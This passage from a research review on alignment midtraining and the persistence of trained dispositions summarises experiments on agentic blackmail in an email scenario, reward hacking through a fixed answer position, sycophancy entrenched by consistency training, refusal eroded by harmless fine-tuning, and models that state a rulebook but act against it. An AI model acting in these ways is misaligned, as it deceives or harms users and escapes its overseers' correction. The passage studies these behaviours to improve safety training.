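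The effect is less regular than that experiment suggests. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated it as closely as the published materials allowed on six models. They point out that documents praising American things might make a model more pro-American whatever examples follow. To find out whether the documents change what a model learns from the examples, they calculated

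$$I = T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{cheese}} - T_{\text{documents}} + T_{\text{neither}},$$

where $T$ is how often the model shows the value after each kind of training. Suppose a model chooses American options 50% of the time with neither kind of training, 55% after the cheese conversations, 60% after the documents and 80% after both. The separate gains of 5 and 10 points would predict 65%, so $I$ is 15 points.

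Baines and colleagues tested six models on two values, which gave twelve results. Six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. Their Llama model had the largest effect for American values and none for affordability. They trained each version only once, whereas Li and colleagues repeated their training four times. Even so, such mixed results would be surprising if the method worked reliably.

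Li and colleagues also applied the method to misconduct by AI agents. Their spec discussed how fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The example conversations were single exchanges without tools, while the test was a version of Anthropic's email scenario.

| Misconduct in the email test (%) | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68 | 54 |
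| Conversations that included reasoning about the spec | 48 | 14 |
| Documents, then conversations | 5 | 7 |

Without the documents, Qwen2.5-32B also needed about 40 times as many conversations to do equally well. With Qwen3-32B, the documents' advantage disappeared at the largest scale, because enough conversations with reasoning brought misconduct close to zero without them. The spec dealt with exactly the temptations in the test, so these results don't show what documents about general good character would do.

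### Reasons or more detail?

A document that explains a rule is also longer and more specific than one that only states it. Li and colleagues controlled for this by writing three specs with the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second added the reasons for each rule, and the third added narrower rules until it was as long as the second. The models trained on equal amounts of text about each spec.

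Adding narrower rules and adding reasons both reduced misconduct, so some of the benefit comes from the extra detail. Reasons helped more than narrower rules against one fault, in which the model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify something harmful. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time after training on the bare rules, 12% with the narrower rules, and 2% with the reasons.

A later experiment found almost no benefit from giving reasons. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the same five rules in three versions. The first gave no reasons, the second justified the rules on the grounds that the constitution assigned them, and the third derived four of the rules from the fifth, which was to favour America. The resulting models differed little on tests of misalignment and honesty. When the researchers rewarded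 harmful answers to requests disguised as mathematics, all three models learned to give them at similar rates.

The reasons in that experiment were rather strange. The model was to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. That makes harmlessness a means to national advantage and doesn't help a model judge what is harmful. Li and colleagues instead wrote reasons that explained what each rule was for. Together, the two results suggest that a reason has to help the model apply the rule, though nobody has directly compared good and bad reasons for the same rules.

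### A rulebook for trading ships

Baines and colleagues tested how well documents work when the later examples are less helpful. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages, so that the model would have few associations with it from pretraining. A clerk can follow the Charter, a set of rules that never mentions price, or hire whichever crew is cheapest.

Suppose two crews have the skills for a voyage. One has made seven voyages this year and charges 300 coins, and the other has made nine and charges 200. The Charter favours the crew with fewer voyages, while a clerk who maximises profit hires the cheaper one. In an ambiguous example, the crew with fewer voyages is also cheaper, so both criteria favour the same crew.

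The researchers trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the Charter, about clerks who maximise profit, or about unrelated subjects. After general training in following instructions, each copy learned the task from 8,192 examples. The researchers then tested the copies on voyages where the Charter and profit favoured different crews.

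| Share of choices that followed the Charter (%) | All examples ambiguous | 164 examples favour profit | 164 examples favour the Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents about the Charter | 90 | 13 | 92 |
| Unrelated documents | 37 | 5 | 77 |
| Documents about profit | 5 | 0 | 38 |

When every example was ambiguous, the model's choices depended on the documents, as they had with the cheeses. Replacing 164 examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit reduced how often the model followed the Charter from 90% to 13%. The documents about profit were somewhat harder to override. The copy trained on them still chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%, after 164 examples that favoured the Charter.

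The 164 short examples can outweigh 190 million tokens because they were the only examples that distinguished the two motives. Maximising profit fitted all 8,192 examples, while following the Charter fitted only 8,028. Disambiguating examples were just as powerful in CoinRun and the grammar experiments, but there they favoured the intended target, whereas here they favoured the wrong one.

A simple calculation shows why more documents would not help much. Treat the documents as setting the odds that a model begins with, and each example as multiplying those odds by how much better it fits one motive than the other:

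$$\frac{P(\text{Charter}\mid\text{examples})}{P(\text{profit}\mid\text{examples})}=\frac{P(\text{Charter})}{P(\text{profit})}\times\prod_i\frac{P(\text{example}_i\mid\text{Charter})}{P(\text{example}_i\mid\text{profit})}.$$

An ambiguous example fits the Charter and profit equally well, so it multiplies the odds by 1, and even thousands of them don't weaken the documents' effect. Suppose the documents set the odds at nine to one for the Charter, and each conflicting example fits profit only 10% better. After 164 conflicting examples, the odds are about 680,000 to one against the Charter. Starting at 45 to one instead would make little difference. Real training is much less tidy, and the copy still followed the Charter 13% of the time. But when the researchers increased the documents to a billion tokens, that figure rose only to 17%.

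### Rules that no example demonstrated

The Charter has seven rules for choosing a crew. In another experiment, all the fine-tuning examples favoured the Charter, but only five of the rules ever decided the outcome. The other two appeared only in the documents. One excludes crews that have already made three voyages that week, and the other settles some ties in favour of crews that have had more voyages deferred.

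All the models learned the five demonstrated rules, whichever documents they were trained on. On voyages that depended on the other two rules, GLM-4.5-Air made the right choice 19% of the time after training on unrelated documents and 53% after training on documents about the Charter. In Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model, the rate rose only from 26% to 37%. This small gain is a more serious problem for the method than the 164 conflicting examples, because nothing in the fine-tuning contradicted the documents.

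About half of the Charter documents contained worked cases in which a clerk applied a rule to particular crews. When the researchers replaced the worked cases for the two undemonstrated rules with general descriptions of the same length, the benefit shrank in both models. In a separate test on Gemma 3 12B, they removed the worked cases for every rule and fine-tuned the model on ambiguous examples. It then followed the Charter 37% of the time, compared with 65% after the full set of documents and 22% after unrelated ones. Much of what models seem to learn from a principle may therefore come from examples in the documents. The stories about well-behaved AI that Kutasov and colleagues used also show characters acting as well as explaining themselves.

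Fine-tuning a model on some rules can even make it less likely to apply others. Baines and colleagues invented a version of the Python programming language and trained models on documents about it. They then fine-tuned the models on programs that used four of its unusual rules but not four others. GLM-4.5-Air applied the four rules missing from those programs 75% of the time before fine-tuning and 50% of the time after 1,024 examples.

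### Stated and enacted values

The copy that followed the Charter 90% of the time and the copy that followed it 13% of the time were almost indistinguishable in conversation. They did equally well on a quiz about the seven rules and listed the same criteria when asked how they would choose a crew. When Baines and colleagues asked about everyday choices between rules and profit, such as whether to give an order to the supplier owed it under a fairness policy or to a cheaper one, the two copies favoured the rule about equally often.

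In another version of the experiment, a model wrote out its reasoning before each choice. It often discussed the Charter, sometimes in the documents' exact words, and then hired the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or disregarded them.

Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a similar gap in Gemini 3 Flash. The first models trained on documents could list the intended traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. Kutasov and colleagues, however, compared models that were trained on different sets of documents about the constitution and then given the same kind of general fine-tuning. The models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less often. Knowledge of a principle may be a good predictor of behaviour among models with similar later training, but of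 very little use when that training differs. An interview would not have revealed any of the effect of the 164 examples.

### How both sets of results can hold

Baines and colleagues linked the encouraging and discouraging results most clearly when they repeated the email test on Qwen2.5-32B and replaced some of the good example answers with answers that violated the spec. With no bad answers, the model trained on documents and conversations misbehaved 6% of the time, compared with 44% for the model trained only on conversations. With 2% bad answers, the rates were 31% and 65%. The documents still roughly halved misconduct, but the model trained on them misbehaved about five times as often as it had with no bad answers. With 20% bad answers, it misbehaved 67% of the time, the same rate as the original model.

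So documents help most when later examples are consistent with them or leave the question open. Li and colleagues, like Kutasov and colleagues, followed their documents with training that rewarded or demonstrated good behaviour. That is a reasonable test of a careful developer's method, but real training data contain mistakes, and a task that rewards cheating has an effect like that of a batch of examples that conflict with the documents. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would probably not stop a model from learning to cheat where training encourages it.

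The kind of later training matters even without a conflict. When Baines and colleagues taught the ambiguous task to a Gemma 4 model by reinforcement learning, without written reasoning, the Charter documents raised Charter-following by only 8 percentage points, much less than with supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports an experiment in which no alignment examples followed the documents. The researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of stories and articles about AI systems choosing safe actions, and a second copy on similar texts about unsafe ones. Both copies then trained on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. Afterward they still differed on questions close to the documents, but not consistently in realistic chats or agent tasks. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that documents and example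 conversations have much more effect together than separately.

Model size explains less. Documents about the Charter had no effect on the smallest model Baines and colleagues tried, which had 4 billion weights. Training on 50 million tokens of documents and ambiguous examples raised Charter-following by 43 points in a model with 12 billion weights and by 36 points in one with 27 billion. GLM-4.5-Air gained 53 points, but it was trained on more documents. None of the larger models resisted the 2% of conflicting examples, and the cheese experiment worked in a model with only 8 billion weights. The leading companies' models are much larger than any of these, so they could still behave differently.

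The quality of the data probably matters more, judging by how much a single round of rewriting achieved. Google DeepMind's team spent weeks on documents without getting good results. They had more success after they planned what each document would show, how and why, and then rewrote it critically, although they did not test these changes separately. They also found that sensible examples can teach a bad habit when they are too alike. Their examples of asking for clarification of vague requests produced a model that asked for clarification about 1 + 1. Baines and colleagues filtered their documents carefully but say that the leading companies may have better methods.

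Comparisons between documents and conversations can mislead simply because one provides more relevant text than the other. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), a small model scored 77% on a test of compassion for animals after training on documents and 40% after training on questions and answers, but the documents gave it about 27 times as much relevant text.

The documents also differed in what they taught. Refusing to blackmail someone follows from values a model has read about throughout pretraining, so a document only has to connect the situation to those values. By contrast, nobody could work out from the rest of the Charter that a tie should go to the crew with more deferred voyages. The documents mostly justified each rule by the clerk's duty to apply the Charter exactly. This is close to the uninformative reason Khursheed and colleagues tried, which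 was that the constitution assigns the rules. The experiment is therefore a strong test of whether a model will follow a whole rulebook after practising part of it, but a weaker test of whether understanding a principle helps.

A revised Charter could test the second question. Every rule would serve one aim, such as sharing work fairly between crews. One copy of the model would read documents that gave the rules and explained how they served the aim. Another copy would read documents of the same length that gave the same rules without the aim. Both would train on examples of five rules, then face voyages that depended on a sixth. The aim would imply this sixth rule, but neither the documents nor the examples would mention it. If the copy that knew the aim chose better on those voyages, it would have applied the principle to a new case.

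## Testing whether a disposition survives further training

A model that has learned a good disposition can lose it. In the trading-ship experiment, replacing 2% of the fine-tuning examples with conflicting ones undid most of what the model had learned from the documents. The feedback hypothesis predicts that the behaviour that is rewarded in later training will last and the other will fade. To test this, an experimenter has to distinguish between several meanings of "continued feedback".

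### Four kinds of later training

Suppose a model has learned to be honest about the evidence. Its developers might keep rewarding honesty, stop training the model, train it on something unrelated, or reward it for telling users what they want to hear. Each case has a rough human counterpart.

| What happens next | Human situation | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| The same feedback continues | Someone keeps the friends whose approval they grew up with | Friends react every day, but a model learns only when its developers run more training |
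| Training stops | A castaway has nobody left to impress | The castaway goes on learning and forgetting, but a released model's weights stay the same |
| Training continues on something unrelated | Someone takes a job where nobody notices their manners | The person can practise good manners at home, but a model in training practises only what its training tasks call for |
| Training rewards the opposite | Someone joins a gang that admires cruelty | The person can leave, but a model can't leave its training |

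The second row matters most for a model in ordinary use, because its weights are fixed and so its dispositions can't fade. If the model starts behaving badly after release, the cause must be a new kind of situation or prompt. The third row is less safe than it looks, because the weights that produce honest answers also help produce the model's other output. Training on programming can therefore change a model's honesty even if it never rewards or penalises honesty.

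The taste for sugar doesn't fit neatly into any row, because the same later experience can provide continued feedback for a cue but no feedback for the target. An experimenter has to specify whether each condition refers to the cue or the target.

The cleanest design starts with one trained model and makes four copies, one for each condition. Three of the copies get further training, each on the same number of examples. The experimenter also needs models that receive only the later training, because it may affect the behaviour by itself.

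### Measuring how much remains

Persistence is the share of a trained change in behaviour that remains after later training. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, measured it for models that first trained on safety and then on helpfulness:

$$\text{persistence}=\frac{S_{\text{both}}-S_{\text{help}}}{S_{\text{safe}}-S_{\text{help}}}.$$

$S_{\text{both}}$ is the safety score after both stages, $S_{\text{help}}$ is the score after helpfulness training alone, and $S_{\text{safe}}$ is the score after safety training alone. For example, if a model scores 2.6 after safety training alone, 1.6 after helpfulness training alone, and 2.4 after both, on a scale from 0 to 3, then safety training alone gives a score 1.0 higher than helpfulness training alone. After both stages, 0.8 of that difference remains, so persistence is 80%. A score of 1.6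 after both stages would mean zero persistence, and a score of 2.6 would mean 100%.

The comparison with helpfulness training alone avoids crediting safety training with an effect it didn't have. If helpfulness training alone also produced a score of 2.4, safety training would have contributed nothing to a score of 2.4 after both stages. The formula becomes unreliable when the first stage had little effect, because it then divides by a number close to zero.

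Plaut used 144 tasks in which an agent works with simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky to carry out carelessly, so the safe response is seldom to refuse. In one task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without saying by how much. Qwen2.5-7B guessed a new dose and overwrote an existing order. A safe agent would have asked the user for the dose first.

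All four open models in Plaut's study, which had between 7 and 14 billion weights, already tended to act at the first opportunity. He had expected to find models that behaved safely until helpfulness training made them less safe. Since none of the four did, he gave them safety training himself, using direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely. He used half the tasks for training and half for testing. Two other models graded the responses, and Plaut always tested a model with the grader that had not scored its training data.

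After safety training, Qwen2.5-7B asked for the correct dose. On average, 84% of the four models' safety gains survived helpfulness training, ranging from 64% to 105%. A figure above 100% means that safety improved slightly during helpfulness training, which is probably noise. When the order was reversed, almost none of the helpfulness gains survived, and the models ended up about as unhelpful as those trained only on safety.

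Phi 4, one of the four models, had an average persistence of 76% in the runs that allowed the largest changes, but the results differed by grader. Its published scores give 97% for the copies that one grader tested and 62% for the copies that the other tested.

A more serious problem is that the helpfulness training may have been weak. Plaut doubts this but has not ruled it out, and his published scores make it look likely. In the same set of runs, helpfulness training alone left the models' average helpfulness unchanged at about 2.2 out of 3. Safety training lowered it to about 1.5, and the helpfulness training that followed raised it only to about 1.6. Training that had so little effect on helpfulness was unlikely to undo the effects of the earlier safety training.

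The study mainly tests the third condition, unrelated training, because the helpfulness and safety scores of the training responses were almost uncorrelated. Yet the models that became safer generally became less helpful. This happened even when Plaut rewarded both qualities at once, although some training responses scored well on both.

### How harmless examples erode refusal

Research on chat models had led Plaut to expect the opposite result. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ordinary instructions and answers with no harmful content or refusals. They either changed all the weights or used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. They also gave the model a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, on which guessing would score 25%.

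| Later training | Harmful requests answered (%) | Knowledge test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 68.6 |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4 | 55.0 |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2 | 28.0 |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4 | 68.2 |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8 | 65.3 |

Changing all the weights damaged much else besides refusal. After 5,000 examples the model did little better than guessing on the knowledge test, so the second and third rows partly reflect a general loss of ability. The last row is better evidence that refusal is especially fragile, because that model kept nearly all its knowledge but answered almost half the harmful requests.

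Extra safety training beforehand didn't prevent this. Guo and colleagues trained one copy on 256 refusals and another on about 10,000, and neither then answered any of the harmful requests. After further training of all weights on 100 harmless examples, the first copy answered 85.7% of the harmful requests and the second 59.6%. The researchers also tried choosing the harmless examples whose effect on the weights conflicted least with refusal. One method of choosing them lowered the first copy's rate from 83.0% to 54.2%, so a few examples that happened to conflict with refusal can't be the whole explanation.

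The disposition seems to have been overridden rather than erased. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring harmful answers back to 0%, and after 5,000 harmless examples, 50 were enough. In the copy that had been trained on 10,000 refusals, starting the answer with an apology lowered the rate of harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1% without any retraining. Inside that model, the signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew earlier and became stronger. When the researchers replaced the activity in the last layer with activity from before the harmless training, 97% of the model's lean toward refusal returned.

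### Why the agents kept more than the chat models

Plaut used only LoRA, which also protected refusal when Guo and colleagues trained on 100 examples. LoRA can't fully explain the difference between their results, because it gave much less protection at 5,000 examples and Plaut's helpfulness stage used thousands of pairs. Plaut's gentler training may account for much of the difference. Guo and colleagues went through their data five times, and each update in their LoRA runs was about four times as large as Plaut's.

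The training method also differed. Direct preference optimisation penalises a model for moving far from its state at the start of the stage, while ordinary fine-tuning has no such restraint. Plaut notes that his safety stage had the same penalty and still changed the models far more than the helpfulness stage did. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that another restrained method, reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, improved reasoning while maintaining or strengthening safety.

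Further training also puts different pressure on the two dispositions. In ordinary instruction data, every answer begins by doing what the user asked, so even harmless examples may make a model less likely to produce the opening words of a refusal. An agent that asks which dose the doctor wants is both safe and fairly helpful. Plaut's graders typically gave such behaviour 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness, while a flat refusal got 3 and 0. Helpfulness training therefore put less pressure on asking than on refusing.

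An experimenter could separate these explanations by training one model to refuse harmful requests in chat and to ask before taking risky actions as an agent. One copy would then get Plaut's later training, and another would get Guo and colleagues'. If asking outlasted refusing in both copies, the dispositions would explain the difference. If both dispositions lasted under Plaut's training and faded under Guo and colleagues', the training would explain it.

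### Unrelated training can mean many things

Further training on harmless data can weaken or strengthen a disposition, depending on the subject. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a small Llama model that had learned compassion for animals from invented documents. They trained one copy on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness and the other on 5,000 examples of programming. Before this fine-tuning, the model scored 60.2% on 30 English questions about the treatment of animals. Afterwards, the helpfulness copy scored 35.7% and the programming copy scored 65.2%.

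Helpfulness data may interfere with compassion more directly than programming data does, since both helpfulness and compassion affect how a model gives advice. But the helpfulness copy's score on moral questions that went beyond animals also fell, from 58.0% to 46.4%, while the programming copy's rose to 71.9%. The loss of compassion may therefore have been only part of a general decline in the model's answers caused by the helpfulness data.

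Reinforcement learning on programming also reduced compassion, though again by less than reinforcement learning on helpfulness. On the full set of 114 questions in many languages, the model scored 30.3% after training on programming and 15.4% after training on helpfulness. The starting score was roughly 44%, as implied by the original model's results in English and in other languages.

How the model acquired the disposition may also affect how long it lasts. Brazilek and Tidmarsh cite earlier work that found that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour learned in fine-tuning, while behaviour learned in pretraining is much more robust. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested something similar on two versions of Qwen3-32B that Li and colleagues had released. Both had been trained on example conversations about the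 spec that discussed fear of shutdown, but only one had first been trained on documents about it.

De la Fuente and Conmy then trained both versions on ordinary questions, using the model's own answers. At its worst point, the version without documents had lost 88% of its improvement on tests of agent misconduct, while the version with documents had lost 39%. They ran the experiment only once. They also measured the losses against the original model rather than a copy of it given the same ordinary training, so these figures don't measure persistence in Plaut's sense.

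Timing mattered too. When de la Fuente and Conmy mixed the ordinary questions into the alignment training from the start, the model kept its good behaviour and regained most of the reasoning ability it had lost through alignment training. When they added the questions only afterwards, the model regained the ability but its good behaviour weakened. In the mixed version, the model kept seeing examples of good behaviour while it practised the ordinary questions.

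The best time to teach a disposition may depend on the disposition. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch, adding short first-person comments to about a tenth of the documents. Each comment assessed the text against a written set of values. Some models were trained on the comments throughout pretraining and others only near its end, and all then had the same fine-tuning. The models trained on the comments throughout followed the written values more closely and made safer choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas, but those trained on them only near the end resisted jailbreaks better. The researchers suspect that recent exposure to the comments strengthens refusal.

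### When the later stage also rewards good behaviour

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the benefits of training on documents about Claude's constitution would survive reinforcement learning. They prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only general fine-tuning, mostly on harmless tasks such as mathematics and coding. The other three were trained on the documents first. One of these then had the same general fine-tuning, another was trained on high-quality examples of harmless behaviour, and the third was trained on conversations about the model's own values.

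All four versions then went through reinforcement learning. The advantage from the documents and the better examples lasted on tests of agent misconduct, knowledge of the constitution and general alignment. Kutasov and colleagues also report that combining these methods with reinforcement learning produced a better model than either would alone.

But they had chosen tasks for this stage that rewarded harmlessness, because those seemed most likely to reduce misconduct. The result therefore belongs in the first row of the table, where the same feedback continues. It shows that reinforcement learning doesn't remove the documents' effect when both encourage the same behavior, which is useful to a developer who plans to reward harmlessness anyway. We still don't know from this result how long the effect would last without that reward.

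OpenAI's experiment with documents about safe and unsafe AI systems is closer to a test of that, because only reasoning tasks followed the documents. The documents' effect on chats and agent tasks was inconsistent. The two companies used different models and documents, so a direct comparison would put a second copy of each of Kutasov and colleagues' four versions through reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding alone.

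### Training toward the opposite

For the fourth condition, Jagadeesh and colleagues took the model they had rewarded for beneficial behaviour in twelve domains and fine-tuned it to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. They did the same to a comparison model and recorded how far each model's scores fell, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Test | Fall in comparison model | Fall in model trained on beneficial behaviour |
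|---|---|---|
| Health conversations | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Health conversations, professional version | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's published rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The harmful training rewarded the opposite behaviour only in medicine. The earlier training gave little protection there, but it stopped the damage from spreading beyond medicine, which was its main benefit. Part of this could be because the model with the earlier training learned the bad advice less well. But the two models' scores on the first health test fell by similar amounts, so weaker learning probably doesn't explain a difference as large as 0.08 against 0.36.

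The comparison has a larger flaw, which Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison model had not yet been through reinforcement learning, so it had received much less training. A long period of reinforcement learning might make many habits harder to change, whatever it rewards. The researchers had another model trained with equal compute on ordinary tasks, and giving it the same harmful fine-tuning would show whether the amount of training explains the result.

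A second test, which changed the prompt but not the weights, did include the equal-compute model. Before each question, the models were given an instruction to act as a careless medical adviser, to act as a careful one, or to give mental-health responses that OpenAI disallows. The table shows average scores on five tests of health and mental health.

| Instruction | Comparison model | Model trained on beneficial behaviour |
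|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Careless medical adviser | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Disallowed mental-health responses | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Careful medical adviser | 0.483 | 0.548 |

Both models improved by about 0.09 when told to be careful, so the trained model still responded to instructions in general and resisted mainly the harmful ones. No training took place during these tests, so they test the second condition, in which the weights are fixed but the situation becomes hostile. All five tests were about health, one of the twelve training domains, so they show less about how well the model would resist pressure in other domains.

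### Feedback that repairs a habit in one place

Researchers can also use later feedback to remove a bad disposition. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, gave models multiple-choice mathematics problems in which the correct answer was always option A. Every rewarded answer was correct, but choosing A without solving the problem earned as much as solving it. They then continued the reinforcement learning for 200 steps with the correct answers in random positions.

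Many of the models learned the habit of choosing A in the first stage. On test problems with shuffled answers, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and was right about as often as random guessing would be. Models could reason correctly and still answer A. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, correctly calculated that one drink cost $2 more than another, which was option D, and then answered A. The larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems, although they received the same rewards.

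The second stage repaired some models much better than others. A grader found that after the first stage, Qwen2.5-3B reasoned to the right answer but chose a wrong option on 66% of problems. After the second stage, it did so on fewer than 1%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the rate fell only from 43% to 25%. On 50 questions about subjects such as biology and logic, the models from two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B training runs still chose A 84% of the time after the second stage. The models from two Llama-3.2-3B runs chose it 76% and 72% of the time.

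Mishra and colleagues also asked each model whether to earn money by killing people, which was option A, or through honest work. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose killing 4% of the time if it had trained only on shuffled problems, 84% after the biased training, and 70% after the repair. When the two options swapped places, it never chose killing, so it was following the position and had not acquired a taste for murder. Plaut's formula works for bad habits too:

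$$\frac{70-4}{84-4}\approx 0.83.$$

On this question, the rate fell from 84% to 70%, so about 83% of the habit remained. With only 50 answers per model, the fall could be due to chance.

The shuffled problems rewarded the target and penalised the habit, which should be the most helpful kind of feedback. But they were all mathematics problems, and the repair was least complete outside mathematics. Later safety training in chats similarly left much of the misconduct in agent tasks untouched. A developer who tests a repair only on the kind of task used to make it will overestimate how well it worked.

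### When a model supplies its own feedback

Some later training uses no outside judgement of whether an answer is good. Consistency training, for example, teaches a model to give similar answers across different attempts at a question or different wordings of it, so the model's own answers serve as the standard. This saves the cost of labelling, but the training doesn't distinguish a good habit from a bad one that the model shows every time.

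A model might answer each question three times and then train on the majority answer. If it flatters the user in 70% of its attempts, the majority answer will be flattering 78% of the time, and training will strengthen the habit. At 30%, the majority answer will be flattering only 22% of the time, and the habit will weaken.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven such methods on 108 models they had deliberately given a fault. Some models cheated on tasks, some had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice, some relied on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews, and some agreed with whatever the user said. These last models learned to agree from ambiguous arithmetic examples in which the user was always right. Across 602 runs, the effect depended strongly on the fault.

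| Fault | Runs in which consistency training reduced it (%) |
|---|---|
| Broad misalignment | 72 |
| Cheating | 63 |
| Relying on a misleading cue | 50 |
| Agreeing with the user | 25 |

Africa and Mani think agreement grew stronger because it was the most consistent habit. Agreeing models used much the same words of praise every time, while cheating models tried many different tricks. When the researchers compared a small and a large model's answers to the same questions, the answers differed about ten times as much on the cheating tasks as on the agreement tasks.

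The majority-vote example explains only part of this. Africa and Mani prove that when a method chooses the highest-scoring of several answers, a fault will grow if higher-scoring answers tend to be more faulty. But in most of their experiments, the scores had little connection with the faults. Training on a single answer per question, with no selection, reduced cheating and broad misalignment about as often as the consistency methods did. It didn't increase agreement with the user, though, so selecting or revising answers does seem to entrench that habit.

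The danger depends on what the model was like beforehand. Consistency training raised the rate of agreeing with wrong answers by an average of 19.8 percentage points in Llama base models but hardly changed it in versions that had already been instruction-trained. Size may also matter. Cheating increased in a few runs on models with 70 billion weights, but the researchers had the resources for only one run of each kind.

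Consistency training also weakened refusal, which was not one of the four faults. On a separate test of harmful requests, the models' average score for harmful compliance rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. A developer who tested only for the fault being treated would have missed this.

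## Running the combined experiment and checking the measurements

Most of the experiments so far varied one thing at a time. An experiment that varies the cue, the training contexts and the later feedback together can also show whether the effect of one depends on the others. For example, feedback might help only after training has separated the cue from the target. With two settings for each, there are eight combinations, and each is an arm of the experiment, a set of models that all get the same kind of training.

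A first attempt is best made with a harmless disposition, such as a model's tendency to admit when it doesn't know the answer to a factual question. A failure would do little damage, and a program can check most answers against the facts.

### Training the eight arms

The researchers first find out what the original model knows by asking it thousands of questions, ten times each. They call a question known if the model gets it right at least nine times and unknown if it never does. They drop the questions that fit neither category and keep 6,000 of each kind. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to answer the known questions and to admit ignorance on the unknown ones. The cue is a reference number above the question, like the number on a customer-service ticket.

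| What varies | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Reference number | On all the unknown questions and none of the known ones | Moved from 600 unknown questions to 600 known ones |
| Contexts | One | Twelve, with 1,000 questions in each |
| Later training | Rewards only the layout of replies to factual questions | Rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones |

Moving the numbers creates 1,200 disambiguating examples, a tenth of the total, while a number still appears 6,000 times. Every context has as many known questions as unknown ones. In the one-context arms, the context varies between training runs, because one unusual context could otherwise decide the result.

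All the arms then get the same amount of reinforcement learning, nine-tenths of it on programming and a tenth on new factual questions. The scoring rule needs care. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a rule encourages guessing if it gives mistakes and admissions of ignorance the same score. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an admission earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $c$ points. A model with probability $p$ of being right gains by answering only if

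$$p-c(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With $c=1$, the model should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. The arms without this feedback get the same questions, but their reward depends only on whether the response follows a requested layout, which an answer and an admission of ignorance can satisfy equally well. The new questions keep each arm's contexts and its link between number and ignorance, so that the later training doesn't break the cue in arms where it is supposed to stay intact.

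The researchers give every arm the same number of tokens and training steps, and pad the shorter prompts with neutral text. They use the same answers in every context, with as few changes as possible. Graders compare the quality of the answers without knowing which arm each one is for.

The experiment also needs a control group of models that get the same amount of training, but on data with no admissions of ignorance, because even harmless fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, as it did with refusal.

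### Writing down the predictions

The test has 300 new unknown questions and 300 new known ones, set in three contexts that no arm trained on. Two rates matter most. The bluffing rate is how often the model answers wrongly instead of admitting ignorance on unknown questions without a reference number. The rate of needless admissions is how often the model says it doesn't know on known questions with one.

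A model that follows the target rarely bluffs and rarely makes needless admissions of ignorance, while one that follows the number often does both. A model that has lost the disposition bluffs often but makes few needless admissions. One that claims ignorance about everything makes many needless admissions but never bluffs, so it would look perfect if we measured only the bluffing rate.

| Hypothesis | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
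|---|---|---|
| Cue | Both rates are much higher if the number always marked unknown questions | Both rates are equally low in the two settings |
| Variety | Even if the number always marked unknown questions, twelve contexts lower both rates | Twelve contexts do no better than one |
| Feedback | Feedback lowers bluffing if training broke the cue, and keeps needless admissions high if it didn't | Feedback changes neither rate |

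The researchers also need a numerical threshold for "no better." They might state in advance that they will treat an effect as absent if its 90% confidence interval lies entirely within 5 percentage points of zero. An interval from −2 to 12 percentage points would then be inconclusive.

They should also name their main comparisons in advance. Eight arms make 28 pairs, so if no arm really differed from any other, tests at the 5% level would still find 1.4 differences on average. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applies a correction for this to a published table of nine models' scores on a knowledge test of 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 possible comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring ranks were no longer significant.

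### Counting questions and training runs

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the bluffing rates the researchers want to tell apart, and $\bar p$ their average. A standard approximation for the number of independent episodes per arm is

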